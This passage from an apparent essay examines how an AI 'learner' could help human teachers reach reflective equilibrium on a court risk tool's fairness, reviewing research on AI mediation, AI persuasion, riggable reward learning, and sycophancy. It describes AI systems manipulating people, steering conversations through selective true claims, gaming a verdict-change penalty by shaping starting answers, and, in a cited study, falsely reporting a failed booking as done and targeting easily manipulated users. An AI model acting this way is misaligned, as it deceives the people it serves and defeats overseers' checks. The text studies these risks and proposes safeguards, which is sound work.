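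Citizens ended up accepting the conception in 35% of the 70,000 runs. They almost never adopted it as one of their own principles (0.3% of runs), and usually accepted it because it followed from something else they believed. The table shows the acceptance rate for each relation between the conception and the outlooks.

| Relation of an outlook to the conception | Acceptance if no outlook has this relation | Acceptance if all four do |
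|---|---|---|
| Supports it | 33.5% | 74.5% |
| Has no connection with it | 39.4% | 0% |
| Contradicts it | About 40% | 0% |

Of these relations, only support helped, as Rawls had assumed. Partial support helped much less than full support. When two outlooks supported the conception and the others were silent or opposed it, citizens accepted it in only 33% to 38% of runs. Lohse also included two logical relations for which he could find no realistic example, and these explain how citizens could accept the conception when no outlook supported it.

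The result for silent outlooks follows almost directly from the design. Citizens start with no judgments that bear on the conception, so only their views on the outlooks can give them a reason to accept it. Teachers do have verdicts on the court tool, and they might accept a principle because it explains those verdicts, even if their wider moral views don't bear on it. Lohse proposes adding such judgments and thinks they are the best candidate for challenging Rawls's assumption. He also proposes adding rival conceptions, which would probably make agreement rarer.

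The percentages also describe individuals rather than whole societies. If citizens accept the conception 74.5% of the time on average, all the members of a group of ten might do so as rarely as 5% of the time (0.745¹⁰). And since the simulated citizens never talk to each other, the study can't show whether discussion would bring them closer together. It does suggest that the learner could usefully check whether each teacher's other principles support a shared principle before proposing it. If a teacher's other principles neither support nor oppose it, the learner can ask what reason she would have for accepting it.

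### How disagreement should affect a teacher

Suppose Amara thinks the court tool is unfair, then learns that Ben and Carla both think it is fair. If each of the three is right about such questions 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and nothing else favours either answer, there is a 70% chance that the tool is fair. If Carla had only repeated what Ben said, the chance would be 50%.

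But nobody can measure how often a teacher is right about fairness, and in this case the calculation would mislead Amara. If Carla corrects Ben's belief about how judges use flags and he changes his mind, the same calculation gives a 70% chance that the tool is unfair.

Amara should therefore ask for reasons before counting how many teachers hold each view. Ben and Carla may know a fact she does not, interpret the question differently, or rely on a principle she has never considered. Any of these would give her something specific to revise or answer. Asking for reasons first extends Scanlon's rule against prejudging any class of judgments to other people's judgments.

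Exchanging reasons will not always end the disagreement, and Tersman's worry about opposite equilibria is harder to dismiss when each person has heard everything the other has to say. Amara then has some reason to be less confident, because Carla is as careful and well informed as she is and still disagrees. She has no obvious reason to adopt Carla's view, since Carla should be less confident too. But Amara might reasonably be more reluctant to impose her principle on defendants.

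### How discussion fails

Discussion can also change people's minds for reasons that have nothing to do with fairness. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) note that some people are heard more than others, some exaggerate their views to gain influence, and some want to look good to the group. They report that citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss policy, have sometimes brought opinions closer together and sometimes driven them further apart.

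If the teachers include both a judge and a former defendant, the judge may dominate the discussion. She is used to being the authority in a courtroom, and the others may defer to her on fairness because she knows more about procedure.

People can conform even when nobody dominates the discussion. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, some people gave a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone before them had given it. A teacher who is unsure about false-alarm rates has much less evidence for judging the group's answer than someone looking at a line.

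Sincere argument can produce polarisation. Suppose four teachers lean towards calling the tool unfair, each for a different reason. After the discussion, each has four reasons for the view she already held and none against it, so she is likely to hold it more firmly. The group may also spend its time on information that everyone already has, so Carla's knowledge of how judges use flags may never come up. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) notes that agreement at the end does not reveal how groups sample unshared information.

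Teachers can also agree on wording while disagreeing about cases. They might all accept that "the tool must not burden one group more than another". Amara takes this to require equal false-alarm rates and concludes that the court tool is unfair. Carla takes it to require that a flag be equally reliable in both groups and concludes that the tool is fair. A learner that recorded only the sentence would wrongly report that the teachers agree on what fairness requires.

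### An AI mediator that writes group statements

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to avoid some of these problems. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Participants, usually in groups of five, never speak to each other directly. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure runs as follows:

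1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another model predicts how each participant would rank them.
3. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks the statements to show. The participants then rank these themselves.
4. They privately write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system drafts revised versions in the same way.
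5. They rank the revised statements and choose between the best of these and the earlier winner.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI statement against a human mediator's | 439 in 75 groups | Participants preferred the AI's 56% of the time |
| Revised statement against the earlier winner | 1,692 in 349 groups | Participants preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
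| Agreement before and after AI mediation | The same 349 groups | Rose by 6 to 9 points |
| Agreement before and after rating each other's opinions | 372 in 75 groups | No significant change |

The AI's advantage over human mediators is small. The mediators had some training and a financial incentive, but they were not professionals, and their statements did not go through a round of criticism. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

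Agreement here means the percentage of a group on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other. If one person in a group of five switches to the majority, agreement rises by 40 points. A rise of eight points therefore equals about one such switch for every five questions discussed. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 23% to 39%.

The last row of the table suggests that reading other people's opinions is not enough to bring a group together, but it does not show that the mediator works better than conversation. The effect also doesn't seem to require an AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

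Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a fair share of influence over the text, with a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people's own positions moved more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that minorities have this influence on the statements only on average, and proposes a voting method that would guarantee it. A teacher who alone objects to the court tool would have good reason to want that guarantee.

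The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. This might mean that good deliberation leads people to similar conclusions, but every group had the same mediator. The researchers found no sign that people had moved towards a side because the statements favoured it. A stronger test would repeat the questions with a differently trained mediator.

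### What studies in 2026 add

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that if the method were extended to a thousand people, an AI trying to please them all might write something short and bland. They suggest dividing them into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables ten at a time. This would let participants check the statement at each stage, but the result could depend on who sits where. For example, if nine teachers sat at three tables of three and each table adopted its majority's view, a view held by only four teachers could win if two of them sat at each of two tables.

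Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested an AI that helps people prepare for a discussion but takes no part in it. They assigned 1,173 people in the United States to 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three public policies by text. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, or watched an unrelated video.

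The chatbot groups had better discussions than the video groups (d = 0.31) and the writing groups (d = 0.27), where d is the difference in standard deviations. Among groups whose members disagreed at the start, the advantage over the video was 0.38. Groups without opposing views showed no clear benefit. The distance between the most extreme opinions in a group also shrank most after the chatbot, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video, though these differences may be due to chance. People's opinions changed by about the same total amount in all three conditions, but in the chatbot groups more of the change happened before the discussion.

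This is encouraging for a procedure in which teachers reflect alone before they meet. However, the quality scores measure how people talk, including whether they justify their claims and respect counterarguments, and don't measure whether their principles fit their verdicts. The same language model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, although the researchers compared its scores with another model's and with human readings of 108 messages.

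*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) shows why polite discussion is weak evidence of good reasoning. Flechtner reviews 1,980 runs with groups of five language-model agents, two thirds of which included a discussion. The agents' discussions scored almost as well as human ones on quality (2.94 against 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4). But on a measure of shared reasoning, the agents gained only about 30% as much as people in citizens' assemblies, even when their instructions spelled out how to deliberate well. The agents also began with about a third of the diversity of human groups. A learner therefore can't save the teachers' time by simulating their meeting and adopting the result.

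### Whether a group statement is an equilibrium

A group statement can be popular without being an equilibrium between principles and cases. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments rated how much they agreed with a text, but they did not derive verdicts from it, apply it to new cases, or check it against their other principles. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process, even if it does not entirely match their own view.

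Flechtner calls the result "underdetermined", because it fits two explanations. The participants may have worked through their differences, or the AI may have found wording that everyone could tolerate. To tell these apart, he suggests using the Deliberative Reason Index, the measure of shared reasoning from his study. People rate a list of considerations and rank several policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate (ρ_C) and how closely their rankings correlate (ρ_P). Then:

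DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |ρ_C − ρ_P| over all pairs)

The index is high when people's conclusions differ about as much as their reasons do. Amara and Carla could still score well if they ranked policies very differently because they weighed the considerations very differently.

If the index used principles instead of considerations and verdicts instead of policies, it could show when people agree on the wording of their principles but reach different verdicts. It would still not prove an equilibrium, because it compares people with each other and doesn't check whether each person's verdicts fit her own principles. Two teachers with the same principles and the same contradictory verdicts would get a perfect score.

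A draft statement becomes a joint equilibrium only if its principles are definite enough to decide cases, every teacher accepts the resulting verdicts, and each teacher can reconcile the statement with her other beliefs. The learner can test the first two conditions by asking the teachers to apply the draft to the same cases in private. If Amara and Carla give opposite answers, they still have a disagreement to settle.

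Some critics also object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A learner rewarded for agreement has an incentive to avoid the cases that divide the teachers, which are the cases where it most needs their help.

### When to use each procedure

| | Separate equilibria | Joint equilibrium |
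|---|---|---|
| Cost | Teachers answer only the learner | Teachers also read and answer each other, and return when the draft changes |
| Independence | Agreement between teachers is some evidence, unless the learner led them to it | Teachers may agree because they influenced each other |
| Risk of influence | Comes mainly from the learner | Comes from the learner and from other teachers |
| Chance of a single answer | High with the right combining rule, but the answer depends on the rule | Uncertain, but an agreed answer needs no such rule |
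| Minorities | Their views stay on record, though the combining rule may override them | They can persuade others or refuse to agree, but may give in to pressure |

The time required is often enough to rule out a purely joint procedure. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediation speeds up the mediator's work but does not reduce the time participants spend reading, writing and returning. Each question took about 15 minutes in the Habermas Machine experiments, so 20 disputed cases would take every teacher about five hours.

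Separate equilibria are better when there are many teachers, when some have power over others, or when the aim is to find out how much people disagree. A joint equilibrium is better for a small group with enough time, especially if its members know different facts or have to live under the same rule. People who have heard the reasons for a rule can also explain it to those it affects, which is harder when the rule is an average that matches nobody's view.

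For a court tool, a mixed procedure seems better than either:

1. Each teacher reaches a separate equilibrium. The learner stores it and does not alter the record later.
2. The learner sorts the disagreements into those about facts, those about the meaning of a word and those about what matters most. It passes on the relevant facts and reasons without naming their source or reporting how many teachers agree.
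3. Each teacher revises her view in private and says what changed her mind.
4. The teachers meet to discuss what still divides them. They speak in random order and write the draft principles themselves.
5. Each teacher applies the draft to the same cases in private, including some new ones. If their verdicts differ, the group returns to the wording.
6. At a deadline fixed beforehand, the learner records the principles everyone accepts, each teacher's reasons for accepting them, and any dissent.

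*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that discovers agreement among people's own positions from AI that generates the agreement itself. In line with this distinction, the teachers write the draft, though the learner may point out that three of them have already said much the same thing. If the learner writes the sentence for them, it generates the agreement and has more opportunity to persuade them.

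The stored equilibria help show whether the meeting changed minds for good reasons. If Ben changes his verdict in step 3 and says he was wrong about how judges use flags, the learner can check whether that is true. If he changes it during the meeting and can't say why, the learner should ask him again in private a few days later.

In this case, Ben would probably join Amara in calling the tool unfair, and Carla might not. All three could still agree that no judge may detain someone because of a flag alone, and the learner could teach that as a joint principle. It would record Carla's verdict on the tool as a dissent, with her reason that a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The people in charge would still have to decide whether the court keeps the tool, and if they sided with Amara and Ben, they would owe Carla an answer to her reason.

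## Limiting the AI's influence over its teachers

In the mixed procedure, teachers spend much of their time alone with the learner, so nobody else is there to object if it leads one of them towards a conclusion. The learner can do this without saying anything false, because it makes many of the choices that shape the conversation.

### Where the learner can steer

| Choice | How the learner could favour equal false-alarm rates |
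|---|---|
| Which case comes next | Ask about exam software that the teacher firmly considers unfair just before asking about the court tool |
| How to word the case | Mention the 100 people wrongly flagged in group A, but not that 80% of flags are right in both groups |
| Which principles to offer | Leave out equal flag precision |
| Which inconsistency to point out | Raise only the verdicts that conflict with rival principles |
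| When to stop | End the dialogue as soon as she accepts the principle, before she has second thoughts |

Human organisers can make some of these choices themselves, most easily the selection of cases. But they cannot write every follow-up question in advance, because a good one depends on what the teacher has just said.

### Why changing the teacher's mind can pay

In an invented example, a learner's score is the share of a teacher's ten verdicts that its principle fits, minus 0.1 if the principle has two parts.

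| Strategy | Verdicts fitted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a simple principle | 7 of 10 | 0.7 |
| Propose a two-part principle | 10 of 10 | 0.9 |
| Propose the simple principle and persuade her on the other three cases | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |

The learner scores highest by changing the teacher's judgments. It can do this without planning to manipulate her, because training it for high scores would reinforce any way of talking that tends to bring verdicts into agreement.

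The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty, p, from the learner's score for each starting verdict that changes, much as the faithfulness score does in the formal model. Persuasion then scores 1 − 3p, which is less than the two-part principle's 0.9 once p exceeds about 0.033. If the learner has thought of only the simple principle, which scores 0.7, persuasion still scores higher until p reaches 0.1.

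The penalty also applies to changes the teacher has good reason to make. Suppose she reached those three verdicts because she misread the arrest figures. With p at 0.05, the learner would earn more by saying nothing about the error and proposing the two-part principle (0.9) than by correcting her (0.85).

The penalty fails completely if the learner also collects the starting verdicts. The learner can then word the three awkward questions so that the teacher agrees with the simple principle from the start. The record then shows ten verdicts that fit the principle and none that changed, so the learner scores 1.0 however large the penalty is.

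### A theory of preferences that an AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model of this problem. In the usual model of a learning agent, each action moves the world from one state to another and earns a reward under a fixed rule. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward rule. They call this model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. In a teaching dialogue, θ would include the teacher's current principles and verdicts.

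The agent tries to maximise a total of the form

U = Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and R_θ is the reward according to a person in cognitive state θ. The formula doesn't specify which θ to use when scoring each step. The choice doesn't matter if some way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach. If no way of acting is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

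They say that an agent influences a person if her θ develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every way of maximising it influences her. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which he values at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

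Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to a teacher.

| What the learner would maximise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her approval at each moment | It pays to change her early so that she approves more later |
| Her approval at the end, looking back | Her earlier views count for nothing, so the learner may change them in any way she ends up endorsing |
| Approval by her initial standards | It may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
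| Approval by the standards she would have developed without the learner | It cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Her approval at each moment, provided that her views develop as they would have without the learner | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her approval of the next step alone | A single step can still sway her, and the learner cannot plan a useful series of questions |
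| Approval by one set of standards chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the standards |
| Outcomes at least as good as doing nothing, by every set of standards she could reach | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

This doesn't rule out a ninth objective that works, but there is reason to doubt that a simple one would. Suppose the learner tells Ben that judges detain nearly everyone the tool flags, and he changes his verdict. He might make the same change, and approve just as much, whether the claim was true or false. An objective that depends only on his views and approval would score both conversations the same. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a different story behind the same numbers can make the influence on Bob look desirable. A designer could add the truth of each claim to the model, but she would then be deciding what counts as legitimate influence,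 and the learner could still mislead Ben by choosing which true claims to tell him.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this work and agrees that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count. It regards influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself. A changing teacher is hard to learn from even when the AI doesn't influence her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a system that only watches someone who is still learning to pursue her goals. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring those goals and show that other guarantees are impossible.

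A learner can also steer the result without changing anyone's mind. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child earns 10 points for becoming a banker if banking is the goal, but only 1 for becoming a doctor if medicine is the goal. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" scores higher by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the learner's actions affect which goal it can expect to end up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts that the learner discovers but cannot change.

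In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, and the agent learned not to ask either of them. Without an answer, it gave the two careers equal weight, so it went straight for the banker's money, which was worth 4.9 points by its own calculation but −0.1 by the parents' standard. A learner that expects a case to overturn its favourite principle has the same incentive not to raise that case.

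Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to give the agent a target it cannot affect. For example, its designers could tell it to follow the instructions that someone would have put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still forge a letter, but it would learn nothing from the forgery about what the envelope would have contained. In a teaching dialogue, the target would be the views a teacher would have reached without the learner. This protects her from the learner's influence, but it also means the learner cannot improve those views, which was the reason for the dialogue. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable".

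### How easily AI changes people's minds

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) gave an early warning. ChatGPT gave conflicting advice on the same moral dilemma, and people's judgments followed the advice even when they knew it came from a chatbot. They also underestimated how much the advice influenced them.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) then examined whether the chatbot's arguments were responsible for its influence. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. The table shows how many of those who read ChatGPT's advice said yes.

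| | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% |

Removing the argument made no significant difference. The results were similar when the researchers attributed the advice to an unnamed moral advisor. The researchers suggest that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a hard choice. Every participant received advice, so the experiment shows the difference between the effects of opposite recommendations, not how far each one moved people. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found that ChatGPT influenced people about as much as experts did, although some decisions were resistant to influence.

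Those experiments used short pieces of advice, while a teaching dialogue is a long conversation. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences. Each chatbot strengthened its users' tendency to reason the same way. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

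Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. That may be right, but participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers. A second experiment, with 274 people, suggests that the effect extended beyond those dilemmas. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's inclination to follow rules, and this was associated with less willingness to vote for all 11 policies in a later survey, on subjects from vaccination to surveillance. The chatbot had not discussed any of these policies. A learner could similarly change a teacher's verdicts on cases it never raised.

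*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive AI is compared with skilled people. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, it compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
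|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human speed and about 55 words per message, its lead disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell when the AI was making things up.

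Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is only partly reassuring for a teaching dialogue, because the learner records a teacher's endpoint when the effect is strongest, and the court may still be using the resulting principle after the teacher has changed her mind again.

It is unclear whether the learner's knowledge of each teacher would make it more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting results on personalised messages. Some researchers found them significantly more persuasive, while others found only small effects.

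Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to persuade. Developers wouldn't give a learner that instruction, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that manipulation can emerge without it when developers reward approval. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a model learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. In another, only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, yet the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, but the result still suggests that checking the learner's conversations with a few confident teachers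 would not show how it treats a hesitant one.

### The reverse danger of sycophancy

A learner can also fail by agreeing with everything the teacher says, which researchers call sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that when users stated a wrong opinion without giving any reason, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. The rate was almost the same whether users presented themselves as beginners or as advanced. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes earlier research in which simple challenges such as "Are you sure?" made models change their answers 46% of the time. It also cites evidence that models trained to be warm are more sycophantic.

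Such a learner would be no use for reflective equilibrium. It might correctly tell a teacher that her verdict on the court tool contradicts her principle, then withdraw the objection when she sounds annoyed. She would keep her original views and be more confident in them. According to *SWAY* (2026), previous studies found that sycophantic models make people surer of their positions without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. It adds that sycophancy can reshape people's moral decisions even when a model claims to be reasoning neutrally.

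Teachers may not complain about a sycophantic AI. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the system again, although it had made their attitudes more extreme. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) warns that such preferences may give developers a reason to keep their models sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that more agreement does not always produce more trust, so the preference isn't universal. It recommends distinguishing how much people like an assistant from what they think after using it, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor test of the learner.

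The penalty for changed verdicts makes sycophancy worse. A learner can avoid the penalty by never challenging the teacher, and if it can always find a complicated principle to fit her verdicts, it loses little by staying silent.

### Where argument ends and manipulation begins

The method requires teachers to change their minds, so the learner has to influence them, but only in some ways. One possible test is to ask the teacher afterwards whether she endorses the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, uses a stricter version. It counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new position represents her values.

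Requiring reflection is sensible, but a teacher's satisfaction with the result is weak evidence on its own, because successful manipulation would also produce it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse her unhealthy food. The assistant learns that she will be more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health. She ends up eating badly and is happy with the result, though it would have horrified her at the start.

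Asking whether the teacher would have approved beforehand is too strict a test. Someone with a prejudice against group A may not want anyone to talk her out of it, so the test could rule out even a good argument against the prejudice.

It seems better to judge how the learner changed a teacher's mind. If the learner passes on Carla's information that judges detain nearly everyone the tool flags, it gives Ben a relevant fact that he can check. He would still have reason to change his verdict if he knew why the learner had mentioned it. If the learner instead tells him that most thoughtful people consider the tool unfair, this may well sway him, but it gives him no information about the tool, and it would stop persuading him if he discovered that the learner says the same to everyone. So a useful test is whether the learner's words would still sway the teacher if the teacher knew how the learner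 chose them and what it left out.

This test also covers one-sided selections of true claims. A learner could give Ben 37 accurate facts about false alarms and none about flag precision. He could check every fact and still be misled, because he would give those facts less weight if he knew what the learner had left out.

Drawing on Krügel and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the people in charge could give some volunteers the learner's conclusion with its argument and others the conclusion alone. If both groups change their verdicts equally often, the argument probably isn't what persuades people. It may still be a good argument, but the learner should not report that teachers accepted the principle because of it.

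Some cases will remain unclear. A story about a man who lost his job after being wrongly flagged might help a teacher understand what a false alarm means, or it might make her forget everyone else. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could include people's preferences about how their own preferences change. The learner could likewise ask each teacher beforehand whether she wants to hear personal stories or other teachers' conclusions, and respect her answer. This would leave fewer decisions to the learner, though a misleading story would still be unacceptable even if she had agreed to hear stories.

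### How well the safeguards work

A person or a fixed questionnaire should record the teacher's starting verdicts before she meets the learner, and the learner should not be able to edit them. This closes the loophole in the toy example and shows how much her verdicts have changed. The questionnaire's wording may also influence her, but it cannot adapt to her answers to improve the learner's score. The record cannot show whether a change was justified, so someone still has to read the conversation that led to it.

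**A comparison panel never interacts with the AI.** Its members should resemble the teachers, judge the same cases and have similar time to reflect. Their final views give an estimate of what the teachers would have thought without the AI, which is the target that Armstrong and colleagues' remedy requires. Lyu and colleagues' second experiment used a simple version of such a panel, a control group that judged the dilemmas alone.

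A difference between the groups would not prove manipulation, because the teachers may have learned something the panel didn't know. The people in charge can therefore give the panel a written list of the facts and arguments that teachers say changed their minds. If the difference then disappears, those reasons probably explain it. If it remains, the learner may have influenced the teachers in some other way.

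The main obstacle is the number of people required. Suppose 50% of the panel and 70% of the teachers consider the court tool unfair. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 93 people. If the figures are 50% and 60%, each group needs nearly 400. Testing a learner once on several hundred volunteers is therefore more practical than recruiting a new panel for every small group of teachers.

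**A second system argues the other side.** This makes it harder for the learner to hide a fact or a rival principle. But the two systems may share a blind spot, especially if they come from the same developer, and the more persuasive one may win even when it is wrong. The teacher might also face more than 70 claims in one conversation if both systems argue as densely as the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

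The systems should therefore write short messages at human speed, and a person should check their factual claims. Even then, the systems would be persuasive. The slowed-down AI moved people by about 10 points, roughly as much as the coached debaters did.

Another safeguard is a second AI that polices the learner during training. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, this helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

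The learner's developers should not reward it for teachers' approval, for ending a dialogue quickly, or for finding principles that fit the revised verdicts. They could reward it for predicting the comparison panel's verdicts, which it cannot affect, and for finding contradictions that an independent checker confirms. The second reward might encourage it to raise trivial contradictions, so the checker should also judge whether they matter.

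Removing these rewards from the dialogue does not undo a language model's earlier training. If its developers trained it on users' approval, it may already be sycophantic. Testers can check by rejecting some of its valid objections without a reason and others with a good reason. A suitable learner would keep its objection in the first case and reconsider it in the second.

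## Deciding when to stop and checking what the system has learned

The dialogue ends when nobody wants a further revision, which is close to how philosophers define the goal. According to the earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has reached the best equilibrium when she is "un-inclined to revise any further" because her judgments, principles and theories together are as credible to her as they can be. If Amara turns down every change the learner proposes, the learner can record that she wants no more changes, but it cannot tell why.

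She may just be tired, or the learner may have talked her into a position she will drop next week. It may also have shown her only cases that her principle handles well. For example, thirty cases about adult defendants could leave her content with a principle she would reject as soon as she saw what it implies for children.

Some teachers may never reach a natural stopping point. An online discussion, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, raises the possibility that a person has no equilibrium at all, because her conclusions keep changing as she revisits old arguments. The encyclopedia entry also allows that new considerations may upset an equilibrium after it is reached. A teacher who stops can therefore rely on the principles only provisionally.

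### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong thinks the problem lies in the definition of reflective equilibrium. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a post on LessWrong, he points out that "the morality judges itself". The process starts from a person's first intuitions, but they play no part in the test for stopping. We know only that the finished view is consistent and that its holder doesn't want to change it, which could also be true of a fanatic's view.

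Armstrong adds that mistakes tend to end the process too early. Once someone wants no further change, she stays as she is, even if she got there by accident. If each round of a dialogue carried a 2% risk of such an accident, the risk over 30 rounds would be about 45%. His example is a person who wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom. Dropping one of these values is easier than balancing both, and the dropped value is then unlikely to come back. Similarly, Amara could end her difficulties with the court tool by no longer caring about flag precision, and she might never ask about it again.

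One commenter suggested that nobody should be allowed to resolve an inconsistency by making their morality less complex, so that it would grow like a body of law instead of shrinking to something like the Ten Commandments. Armstrong liked this and recalled proposing something similar. But another commenter described someone who has one set of moral rules for one race and a different set for another. Adopting a single set for everyone would make her morality both simpler and more consistent, and a dialogue about fairness can hardly forbid that. The learner can still list every consideration that has dropped out since the start and ask the teacher whether she meant to drop it.

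Another suggestion was to stop when the likely benefit of further reflection no longer justifies the effort, and to resume if circumstances change. A court would probably do this anyway. But someone has to estimate the benefit, and a teacher who is confident in a mistaken view will estimate it at zero.

Another commenter proposed running several processes in parallel. Armstrong answered that groups also converge, sometimes badly. Human groups may consider more options or have productive discussions, but we cannot assume that groups of AIs will have these benefits unless we know what produces them.

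Others questioned the goal, suggesting that perhaps no morality is both good and stable under its own scrutiny. If so, people should ask what process of change they want instead of what final state. The most useful reply for a teaching dialogue conceded Armstrong's point that self-consistency is not enough, but held that it is still necessary. The people in charge therefore need further conditions from outside the dialogue. The teacher's initial judgments are one candidate. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as an anchor to something beyond the equilibrium, although they would also anchor it to her prejudices.

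### Four checks on the teacher's endpoint

Restarts and random orders show whether a teacher could have reached different conclusions, and comparison panels show whether she would have reached different ones without the learner. The following checks test whether she has settled on the conclusions she reached. The people in charge should set the pass marks beforehand. The ones given here are judgments about acceptable risk, and a court could reasonably set stricter ones.

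The first check uses cases that neither the teacher nor the learner has seen. By the end of a dialogue, the teacher's principles will fit the cases she has discussed, but perhaps only those. Norman Daniels relied on background theories to expose such "accidental generalizations". According to the encyclopedia, his critics replied that enough cases might expose them too.

The teacher writes down her verdicts on the held-back cases before anyone tells her what her principles imply, and only her first answers count. If the learner could discuss a mismatch with her before the scoring, it could pass the test by persuading her. A reasonable pass mark is nine matches out of ten, with no mismatch on a verdict she is sure of.

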